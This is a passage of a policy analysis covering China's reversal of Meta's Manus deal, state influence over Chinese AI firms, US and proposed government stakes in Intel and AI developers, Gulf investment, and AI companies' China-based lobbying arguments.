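Meta said the purchase complied with the law. It had already closed the deal and begun to build Manus's technology into its own products. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that a person briefed on the order told the Financial Times it was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. The same person thought a finished deal was hard to undo.

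Meta unwound its acquisition of Manus. By June it had stopped sharing data with the start-up, locked Manus employees out of its internal systems and told its own staff not to use Manus for company projects. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that month that early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Tencent and other former shareholders bought Manus from Meta, according to 财新网's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026).

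Manus told users its separation from Meta was necessary "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports. It deleted some of the data users had created since the purchase, though they could save a copy and restore it later. On 1 September it resumed independent operations under its founders.

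Beijing couldn't send inspectors to Singapore or California, but it had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China. The travel ban probably mattered more than the legal argument, since a company like Manus is worth little to a buyer who can't employ the people who built it. The buyers also included Tencent, which can't risk a quarrel with the Chinese government.

A model that includes only the United States and China would have predicted that China would stop an American company from buying a promising Chinese developer, as it did. The model explains the events that led to China's order less well. Manus's founders had tried to move from the Chinese side to the American side, and the first American rules they encountered pushed them out of China. Without the rivalry, they could probably have taken Benchmark's money and stayed in China.

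The order may discourage other founders from moving. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China." Some founders will presumably start their companies elsewhere. Beijing has also told Moonshot AI, StepFun and TikTok's parent ByteDance to get approval before they accept American capital, according to IBTimes UK. Both governments are therefore restricting American investment in Chinese AI, because the United States wants to slow China down and China wants to keep control of its companies.

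### Other ways to influence companies

Chinese AI companies need official approval much more often than American ones. They have to register their models and pass security assessments. Wang and Gewirtz write that the state tests whether models anticipate Beijing's political sensitivities. The American review of new models is voluntary and concerned with hacking. A Chinese model could presumably do well on the political questions and still be dangerous if a hacker used it.

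The state also limits what companies can buy. As Wang and Gewirtz note, its block on Nvidia chips favours Chinese chipmakers. The block hurts AI developers, who have to train on slower chips or find Nvidia ones some other way.

Wang and Gewirtz report that the state has also restricted overseas travel by certain AI researchers, but they don't name the researchers or their employers. The restrictions protect Chinese technology from foreign recruiters and spies. They also cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues abroad, and give talented people a reason to leave before they become important enough for the state to stop them.

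The Cairo Review lists several gentler methods, none of which requires the state to own shares. State-owned companies build large computing centres where AI developers rent capacity. Ministries set technical standards and buy AI services, and officials give informal advice that a company would be unwise to ignore.

The Chinese state is also made up of many governments. The Cairo Review says the industry depends on intense competition across Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A city that attracts a successful company gains jobs and tax revenue, so its officials have reason to offer subsidies even when another city is already backing a similar company. A single planner would regard much of this duplication as waste, but it allows a founder whom one city turns down to try another.

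### What companies still decide

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and Liang has told investors that it will continue to do so. This makes sense for a company with too few chips to serve the whole world, because other people can run the models on their own chips. It is an odder policy for a country in a race, since anyone in America can download the models.

The state can also benefit. In The Wire China, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang points out that widely used open models create demand for Chinese hardware if DeepSeek optimises them for Huawei's chips. The Cairo Review adds that American restrictions such as the Fable 5 ban make these models more attractive abroad, because Washington can't switch them off.

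DeepSeek also sets its own prices. It made a 75 percent discount on V4 Pro permanent, leaving the model about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the text users send and 35 times cheaper for the text the model generates. In September Liang told investors that annualized revenue had reached $1 billion. That is small for a company its investors valued at around $74 billion, and state-owned shareholders presumably want revenue to grow eventually.

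DeepSeek has several large competitors in China. When its first funding round closed in June, the stock market valued Zhipu at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion, and private investors valued Moonshot AI at $30 billion. Alibaba develops its own models and has reportedly invested in all three. It paid for some of those shares with cloud credits, so the start-ups have to do part of their computing on Alibaba's servers. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, these companies would be separate teams, and the leading Chinese company would have to worry about domestic rivals as well as American ones.

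A stock-market listing gives a company money that doesn't depend on officials' favour, and lets early investors sell their shares. Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices fell considerably, partly because early shareholders sold once they were free to. DeepSeek raised extra money in October in case the AI boom ends. It plans to list in Shanghai early in 2027 and has hired the state-owned bank Citic Securities, one of its new investors, to advise it.

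### What control has cost

A Shanghai listing requires official approval. Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, lost that approval in 2020, when the authorities stopped its roughly $34 billion flotation two days before the shares were due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong. New rules and investigations then affected most of the technology industry.

Wang and Gewirtz say the consequences included a fall in Alibaba's share price and a collapse in venture capital funding. They also hear bitter complaints about government overreach from people at Chinese AI laboratories. Investors had learned that officials could cancel the event at which backers expected to get their money back, which makes any start-up a worse investment.

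The campaign wasn't the only cause of the collapse. The pandemic and a property slump hurt the Chinese economy in the same years, and American investors were withdrawing for political reasons. No one has separated these effects, so the collapse is good evidence that state control does economic damage, but it doesn't establish how much.

DeepSeek's success in raising 155 billion yuan does not show that Chinese venture capital has recovered from the damage. Technology companies supplied about 42 percent of the money and state investors 19 percent, with venture capital and private equity in third place. DeepSeek also had a famous product before it sought outside investment. Venture capital matters most to companies that have nothing to show yet, and few founders own a hedge fund that can support them at that stage, as DeepSeek's did.

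Beijing seems to have noticed the problem. Ma and Liang both attended a meeting with Xi in February 2025, and a law passed later that year affirmed the importance of private companies. The order against Manus came a year after that, so founders can reasonably doubt how much to rely on the reassurance.

### Does the state lead or follow?

The best evidence that Chinese AI companies are instruments of policy is that the state can make companies act against their commercial interests. It got Meta to give up Manus and made Chinese developers do without Nvidia chips they had ordered. Wang and Gewirtz write that nobody in China questions whether the state will ultimately prevail over companies.

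The opposing view is that the state backs companies once they have succeeded. DeepSeek's history fits this view well. A hedge fund paid for the models that made DeepSeek famous, the national AI fund bought its 0.28 percent stake more than a year later, and most of the state money came when investors already valued the company at 500 billion yuan. Officials also let Manus move to Singapore and intervened only after Meta had bought it.

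Zhang takes a position between these views. She compares the Chinese government to a company that runs a digital platform. It attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. She thinks it naive to see the investment in DeepSeek as simple support for a national champion. In her view, the national fund bought into DeepSeek to align its work with that of Chinese chipmakers. Her account explains the treatment of Manus very well, but it is less convincing about the fund's stake, because DeepSeek was working with Huawei before it took any state money, and 1 billion yuan is a small sum for a company that raised 50 billion.

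The evidence best supports the second view of how these companies began, and the first view of what happens when one of them tries to do something Beijing dislikes. A two-country model can therefore predict what Beijing will forbid better than what Chinese companies will build. However, the evidence probably understates official influence, because informal instructions rarely become public.

The two also describe different goals. According to The Cairo Review, official policy aims to spread AI through industry, public services and science, under the slogan "AI Plus", and to make China's AI "self-reliant and controllable". China could achieve all of that without being the first to build AGI. Liang's stated aim is AGI. He told investors that DeepSeek is interested only in making its models more intelligent. Founders say such things when raising money, but Liang also put foundational research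 ahead of short-term profit, which isn't an obvious way to attract investors.

So far the two goals have rarely conflicted, since better models help with both. They would conflict if DeepSeek needed Nvidia chips for a breakthrough and Beijing insisted on Huawei's, or if DeepSeek built a model that officials considered too dangerous to release openly. It isn't publicly known whether Beijing has ever ordered a Chinese company to withhold a model's weights.

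## Governments as shareholders in AI companies

State investors hold about 5 percent of DeepSeek, and the American government has owned roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025. During 2026, President Trump, Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders each suggested that the public should own part of the companies that build frontier AI, and in November Trump began to talk about a stake in Nvidia. None of these ideas had led to an announced deal by 2 December. Gulf governments already had investments in American AI companies.

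### The Intel stake

Intel designs processors and, through its foundry business, makes chips for other companies. The Biden administration awarded Intel grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chipmaking back to America. Much of that money was still unpaid when the Trump administration asked for Intel shares.

The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new Intel shares, or about $20.47 each, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid grant money, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government had already awarded Intel both sums, so the shares cost it nothing extra. It also bought them below the market price, which gave it an immediate paper gain of about $1.9 billion.

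The US government owns 10 percent of Intel but has little control over the company, although Trump wrote that America now "fully owns and controls" that share (Price and Liedtke, 2025). The Commerce Department holds the shares, has no seat on the board, and must normally vote for the board's nominees and proposals. It can vote as it likes only if a proposal would breach its agreement with Intel, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under that agreement, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

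The US government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel helps the company's directors keep their seats, although OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Howard Lutnick described the shares as non-voting. If other shareholders tried to replace the board and everyone voted, the government would vote its shares for the current directors, so the challengers would need about 55.5 percent of the remaining shares to win.

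A separate clause gives the government more influence over whether Intel sells its factories. The government holds warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years. Intel could still legally sell the factories, but the government could then use the warrants to profit at the expense of other shareholders. In late October 2026, when Intel's shares were worth about $95, that profit would have been roughly $18 billion.

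Another clause could give the government a financial reason to withhold its Secure Enclave payments. About 159 million of the shares are in escrow, and the government receives them as it makes those payments. If some payments never arrive, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares for free and forfeits the rest. Since it pays $20 a share but would get half the shares anyway, each additional share effectively costs it $40. Intel's shares traded at about $25 when it signed the deal, so the government would have done better as an investor by not paying, though at October's price it does better by paying. A government that wants secure chips presumably has other reasons to pay, but a grant would not have created this incentive.

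The government also gave up some of its power over Intel. It dropped its rights to reclaim, or take profits from, $2.2 billion of grants it had already paid, and released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant agreement. Tierney's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025) criticises the government for turning conditional grants into permanent, unconditional capital. The stake has done very well as an investment. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts it at roughly $41 billion in late October, down from a peak of $61 billion.

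### How Intel came to agree

Days before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. By Trump's account, he then suggested to Tan that Intel give the government 10 percent, and Tan agreed.

Documents prepared for Intel's board describe heavier pressure. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes them from an unsealed lawsuit. According to these documents, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences", and that the board should consider what a friendly administration could do for Intel, "including with customers". The full notes of the board's meetings are still sealed at Intel's request, so it isn't clear how much these warnings influenced the directors.

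Intel shareholder Richard Paisner filed the lawsuit against the directors and Lutnick in March 2026. He alleges that the board gave away $11 billion of stock for nothing meaningful because of extortionate threats, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). In April the Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware court to a federal one, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports. The board can reply that the deal brought in money sooner and with fewer conditions.

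It's also uncertain whether the government had the right to demand Intel shares in exchange for grants it had already awarded. A former Pentagon official argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that Intel's shareholders are challenging this demand when Congress seems unable to. Intel warned investors in 2025 that a court or Congress might find the deal unauthorised or void.

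Rivalry with China gives America a good reason to subsidise chip factories at home, so a model with only two countries would predict the subsidies that Congress approved in 2022. The model is much worse at explaining why the government later wanted shares, since the stake added no new money for the factories.

### The proposals of 2026

*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing a public stake with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year when the talks became known in June. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to finance a fund for American households. Trump confirmed on 5 June that he was considering the idea and said "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI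 as companies in which the government might take stakes.

In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the discussions as early. Altman's idea was reportedly for every leading AI developer, not just OpenAI, to give up 5 percent, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, it would cover companies with more than $200 million of gross receipts from AI, including data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, so Google would have to split up.

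The idea of a stake in Nvidia is less developed. On 23 November, the day Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", as Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports. White House officials then told Semafor that his comments "should be taken seriously". But Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026), which adds that Nvidia has no comparable grants to convert into shares.

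| Company | Government's share | Powers attached | Status on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 percent | Votes that normally follow the board | Agreed in August 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Trump) | Not stated | Not stated | Public remarks in June |
| Leading AI developers (Altman) | 5 percent each | Not stated | Reported in July as an idea in early talks |
| Largest AI companies (Sanders) | 50 percent | Votes and board seats | Bill introduced in June |
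| Nvidia | Not stated | Not stated | Considered by Trump, not raised with the company |

### What the stakes would pay

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5 percent stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in the autumn, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 each.

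Households couldn't spend this money straight away. Shareholders get cash from dividends or from selling shares, and OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until 2030. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would have $2.1 billion to distribute at the March valuation, about $6 a person, and would probably have to sell shares to raise it. Adding 5 percent of every other leading developer would multiply these amounts but still wouldn't give anyone an income.

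*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives much larger numbers. It estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or more than $1,000 per person. But that amount would be hard to get from dividends because the biggest technology companies have almost no cash left after their capital spending.

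If the fund sold shares instead, it would gradually lose its power. Selling 5 percent of its holdings every year would reduce the public's stake from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years.

The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if the companies lost value, the fund would bear half the loss and the payments to households would shrink. Sanders's office writes that the companies would bear the losses and the government wouldn't, which is only partly true.

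### What the stakes would control

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would not let the government choose any directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all. At Anthropic, the founders have 50.1 percent of the general votes, so 5 percent of the Class A shares would carry only about 2.5 percent of those votes. These stakes would give the government less power than it used in June 2026, when it owned no part of either company but got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

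Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the public's shares to bring control. An independent seven-member commission would vote them. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Sanders's office, adds that the public would have equal representation on each board. With half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it couldn't pass one without votes from other shareholders. At Anthropic, half of the Class A shares would carry only about a quarter of the general votes under the current structure, so the board seats would matter more.

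A golden share would give the government a veto without a large investment. The administration has one in U.S. Steel, which gives it power over the company's business decisions but no direct financial stake, according to the Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist*. If the aim is to stop dangerous models, a golden share with a veto over releases would work much better than a claim to 5 percent of the profits, and the government wouldn't lose money each time it used the veto. But a president could use the veto to punish a company, which is already a worry with the informal reviews of new models.

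### Money from the Gulf

American officials are still discussing stakes in AI developers, but Gulf states have already bought some. MGX of Abu Dhabi, a Stargate backer, invested in OpenAI in 2024. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was negotiating a round of up to $30 billion with investors including some from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). The UAE might also agree to supply OpenAI with computing capacity alongside its investment.

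Gulf states have capital and energy, but they need American permission to import the best chips. Washington has used that need to attract investment. When the United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025 on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States that were at least as large and powerful. In November the Commerce Department allowed Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met its security and reporting requirements.

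The UAE can also offer money and computing power to competing American developers, so it helps decide which of them gets more. In a two-country model of the US and China, it would appear, if at all, as a place from which chips might leak to China.

In a July 2025 message to staff that WIRED obtained, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek Gulf investment after all. He thought the region could supply more than $100 billion, and that without Gulf money Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He disliked the idea of enriching dictators, but wrote that a company can hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He still opposed building large training clusters in the region, because an authoritarian government might use the hardware to gain military power.

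Amodei wanted investors who would supply only money, but he admitted that the hope of investment in later rounds could give them some influence. The deal that OpenAI was reportedly negotiating would give an investor more influence, because an investor that also houses the company's chips can threaten to withhold both funding and access to the chips.

### The case for a public share

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share in the wealth. Altman has argued that giving people a financial stake is the best way to share the gains, and Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds. If AI eventually replaces a lot of human labour, more of the national income will go to people who own shares, and many Americans own few or none. A public stake would partly make up for this.

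Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders would instead take shares from private owners. Sanders would presumably reply that the public supplied the raw material, its writing and research, and never got paid. That is a reasonable argument for some payment, but it doesn't show that the right amount is half.

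Ordinary taxes could share the gains too. The federal corporate tax already takes 21 percent of profits, more than four times the stake Altman reportedly offered. Shares have the advantage of rising in value as soon as investors expect future profits, whereas a company can postpone its taxable profits for years by spending heavily.

Common ownership might also make companies less reckless, although Sanders doesn't make this argument. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, competitors take more risks the more they mind losing to each other. A fund that owned half of every American developer would lose little if one overtook another, and it could tell their boards that. A fund that owned 5 percent of each would have the same interest but little power to act on it.

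### Owner and regulator

The US government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 43 deals worth around $30 billion by late October. The companies include miners, chipmakers and quantum-computing firms, and most don't develop AI.

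DeHaven compares the government to a referee who has bought part of a team. The government buys from the companies, taxes them, investigates them and can sue them, so he doubts that it can stay neutral once it owns shares in some of them. His concern has some basis in the Intel documents, which suggest that officials offered to help the company find customers as part of the deal. That help might take customers away from Intel's competitors.

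The Commerce Department has the most obvious conflict of interest. It holds the Intel shares, licenses chip exports, and houses the office that tests new AI models. If it had owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic when it imposed the Fable 5 ban, Anthropic would have had good reason to suspect that the department was protecting its investment, and officials would have found it hard to prove otherwise.

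If the government owned a stake in Nvidia, it could lose money from its own security rules. Jefferies estimates that November's rule on rented chips could cost Nvidia up to $62 billion in revenue next year. If half of that were profit (an invented figure), a 10 percent owner would lose up to $3.1 billion. The existing charge on Nvidia's Chinese sales also gives the government a financial reason to weaken its rules, but only for those sales, whereas a shareholder would gain from weaker rules everywhere.

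Trump's own investments complicate this further. He holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, and accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

If the government took the same percentage of every leading developer, as Altman reportedly suggested, it would lose most of its reason to favour one over another. But it would still gain from protecting these companies against newcomers and free open-weight models, and from delaying safety rules that cut their profits. Sanders's bill would give voters the same financial interest. He wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but if a pause in development reduced the value of his fund by a tenth, each American's yearly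 payment would fall by about $100.

A government could reduce the conflict of interest by putting its shares in a separate fund that has no voting rights and operates independently of the agencies that write the rules. In February 2025, Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven notes that none exists and that an executive order can't create one.

At least four agencies now hold the stakes, and none keeps a complete list of them. Only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest abroad, has clear legal authority to own shares. Federal budget rules count share purchases as spending but provide almost no way to record gains, so no budget document shows the rise in the Intel stake's value.

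During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress authorised the government's stakes in banks and created a special inspector general to oversee them. The inspector still complained that taxpayers weren't told what the recipients did with the money, and the government eventually lost about $10 billion on its shares in General Motors. Democrats in Congress have already requested documents on several of the Trump administration's mining stakes, and DeHaven expects them to examine the whole portfolio in 2027.

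## The China argument in American AI policy

In March 2025, OpenAI suggested that a sovereign wealth fund could help pay for American data centres. It warned that if the United States didn't move fast, the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.

The suggestion came in a letter to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. The office received 8,755 comments, according to Mintz (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all wrote within about ten days of one another. Their letters show what each company wanted from the government and which requests it defended by pointing to China.

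### Four letters to the White House

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, cited China as a reason for all five groups of proposals in the company's letter. Anthropic (2025) used the China argument mainly to support export controls, model testing and security at AI laboratories. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) refers to a "global AI competition" but mentions China only in a passage on patents.

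The table compares these three letters. "Fair use" is the rule in American copyright law that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Shield companies that join a voluntary federal partnership; argued from China | No request | Override state laws on frontier models; argued from the cost of a patchwork |
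| Copyright | Protect AI training as fair use; argued from China | No request of its own | Keep fair use and similar exceptions; argued from innovation and science |
| Energy | New power lines, faster permits and public finance; argued from China | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027; argued from foreign competition in general | New power lines and faster permits; argued from rising demand |
| Export controls | Shut China out but relax limits on most other countries; argued from China | Control Nvidia's H20 chip and tighten limits elsewhere; argued from China | Lighten the burden on American cloud companies; argued from competitiveness |
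| Testing of models | Voluntary, with legal protection in return; argued partly from China | By the government, and compulsory if the evidence of danger is strong; argued partly from China | Voluntary, and only by a company's home government; argued from market access |

Meta's letter, quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, was mostly about open-weight models. Meta argued that export controls on them would leave DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to supply the models that everyone else builds on. It also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material is fair use.

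OpenAI had counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. Lehane argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The argument has some merit, since anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and a state attorney general would struggle to fine its developer. But Chinese developers are also regulated at home, where they have to register their models and pass security assessments.

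The copyright argument is weaker. Lehane wrote that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work whatever the law says, and that if American companies can't, "the race for AI is effectively over". The first claim is plausible, but in the second he ignores the option of paying for the work, which more than 400 Hollywood figures pointed out in their own submission. AI companies would have to spend money and time on licences, but Platformer finds it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose as a result.

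Lehane also described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", though there was no public evidence of either at the time. In the same passage, he made the better argument that Chinese law could force the company to hand over data or alter its models.

On energy, OpenAI asked for loans, tax credits and special zones where a national-security waiver could exempt builders from environmental review. In October, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in a year. That capacity serves factories, homes and electric cars as well as data centres, so it isn't comparable to the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic wanted for AI alone. But the comparison with China is more relevant to energy than to copyright, because a shortage of electricity directly limits how many chips a country can run.

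Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments were using cheap energy to attract American developers, citing examples from the Middle East. Four months later, Dario Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would now seek investment from the Gulf.

### Would they have asked anyway?

Google asked for much the same policies as OpenAI on state laws, copyright and energy, but barely mentioned China. This is good evidence that commercial interest explains those requests and that China was an extra argument for them. Platformer also reports that OpenAI and Meta had been lobbying for some of these policies before DeepSeek became widely known.

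Google's one use of the China argument fits the same pattern. In asking to keep an inexpensive procedure for challenging bad patents, it noted that American patents granted to Chinese holders had risen by over 30 percent in a year. Google would presumably want that procedure whoever held the patents. It also asked the government not to hold developers responsible when customers misuse their models, although Fortune (2025) notes that Google could accept federal rules for specific uses of AI.

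Anthropic fits this account less well because it used China to argue for more government oversight. It had tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government must be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American. It also thought that if this testing revealed critical risks, companies like itself should have to test for them.

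Platformer, whose writer discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, thinks the company was presenting its safety concerns in the language of national security to make them acceptable. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". But the national security framing made some rules hard to ask for. A rule protecting Americans from a chatbot's faulty medical advice has no obvious connection to China, so a company or campaigner who wanted one would have needed another argument.

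The companies also drew opposite conclusions about chips from the same premise. The AI diffusion rule, issued in Biden's last days in office, had sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips those in the middle tier could buy. OpenAI wanted to move many countries into the top tier so that they would build on American technology instead of Chinese. Anthropic feared smuggling and wanted to lower the number of chips a middle-tier buyer could order without review, which stood at 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million.

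### What the letters achieved

The Action Plan, titled "Winning the AI Race", came out on 23 July 2025 and contained more than 90 measures, according to WSGR's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Semafor reports that the plan supported open models, as Meta had asked, even though American officials worried about Chinese researchers using Meta's models for military work. Anthropic found many of its own recommendations in the plan, particularly on energy and testing, but still wanted strict export controls.

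The Trump administration's AI Action Plan did not directly address copyright, although Trump argued that America couldn't compete with China if its developers had to pay for everything they trained on. Anthropic wanted the government to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The administration did so for three months, then promised to license the sales.

The China argument seems to have worked best where the policy had few powerful American opponents. Energy permits had opponents, but none as powerful as the entertainment industry on copyright or Nvidia on chips, both of which could make patriotic arguments of their own.

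### Patronage and shelter

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China helps American AI companies get investment, subsidies and government contracts. It argues that such talk also shields them from regulation, because anyone who wants to hold a company to account can be accused of harming the country. The institute also worries that companies will become too strategically important for the government to let them fail.

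According to AI Now, industry has used the China argument to oppose regulation since the mid-2010s. Its examples are a proposed federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. None became law, but most bills in Congress don't, so it's hard to tell how much difference the argument made. The evidence of patronage is more direct. Michael Kratsios, whose office collected the 8,755 comments, had come from the AI company Scale AI, and several other people from the industry held senior posts in the administration.

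In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines whether giving up regulation would achieve its stated purpose. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should dismantle its safety oversight because speed matters more to its security. This idea makes sense only if three assumptions hold.

1. The lead that a country gains by deregulating must last. Abiri thinks it won't, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months.
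2. Regulation must slow companies down a lot. Abiri argues that clear rules often help them by reducing uncertainty about what the law requires.
3. The extra speed must make the country safer overall. He expects the opposite: more hacking and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

If every government accepts the assumptions anyway, each removes safeguards to get ahead, but none gains a lasting lead. Everyone then faces the same dangers with less protection, which Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation.

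Abiri's first point is his strongest, but it also helps his opponents. If a rival is only months behind, a delay of a few months is enough to lose the lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a narrow gap prevents the leader from being careful. Abiri can reply that a lead which disappears so quickly isn't worth much, but Leopold Aschenbrenner would disagree, because he thinks such a lead could be decisive. The disagreement about regulation therefore depends partly on a prediction about technology, which studies of past regulation can't settle.

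On the second assumption, Abiri notes that much of the research concerns environmental rules. Those studies generally find small effects on competitiveness, but carmakers had years to adapt to such rules. Some AI rules are also much more burdensome than others. Publishing a safety plan takes a few people a few weeks, whereas a 30-day review like the White House's delays the release.

The dangers Abiri lists are good reasons to want safeguards, but an American law can't stop a Chinese open-weight model from helping someone make a weapon. His argument supports international rules more strongly than it supports one country's rules.

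### The case that the concern is real

Defenders of the China argument can point out that officials didn't need companies to teach it to them. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, against the wishes of Nvidia, the industry's most important supplier. AI Now accepts much of this, tracing the current policy to Biden officials such as national security adviser Jake Sullivan and noting that the chip rules made Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy".

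Chinese models are also close behind, as Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 during the Fable 5 ban suggested. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the existing race is mainly between American companies. Both can be true, because Chinese companies can be close behind without their government racing to build AGI.

The companies didn't invent the rivalry, but it doesn't justify every policy proposed in its name. The strength of the China argument for a policy depends on how much the policy would slow down Chinese developers or speed up American ones. Restricting exports of the H20 chip would clearly slow down Chinese developers, at least for a while. Patent reform would have very little effect on developers in either country. The effect of abolishing state AI laws depends on what the laws require, and few of the people who wanted to abolish them all at once examined them individually.

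### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Abiri, supporters warned that without this moratorium America would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

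The 99–1 margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. But if the China argument had been as powerful as its critics fear, more than one senator should have voted to keep the moratorium. Many of the 99 strongly favoured beating China and still didn't want to take power away from their own states.

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order after Congress had refused to do so by legislation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), again starts from American leadership in AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

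A president can't repeal a state law, and OpenAI had acknowledged this in its letter in March. A footnote in it explained that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group known as EPIC, has made the same point against the administration at every step since. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows those steps:

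- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
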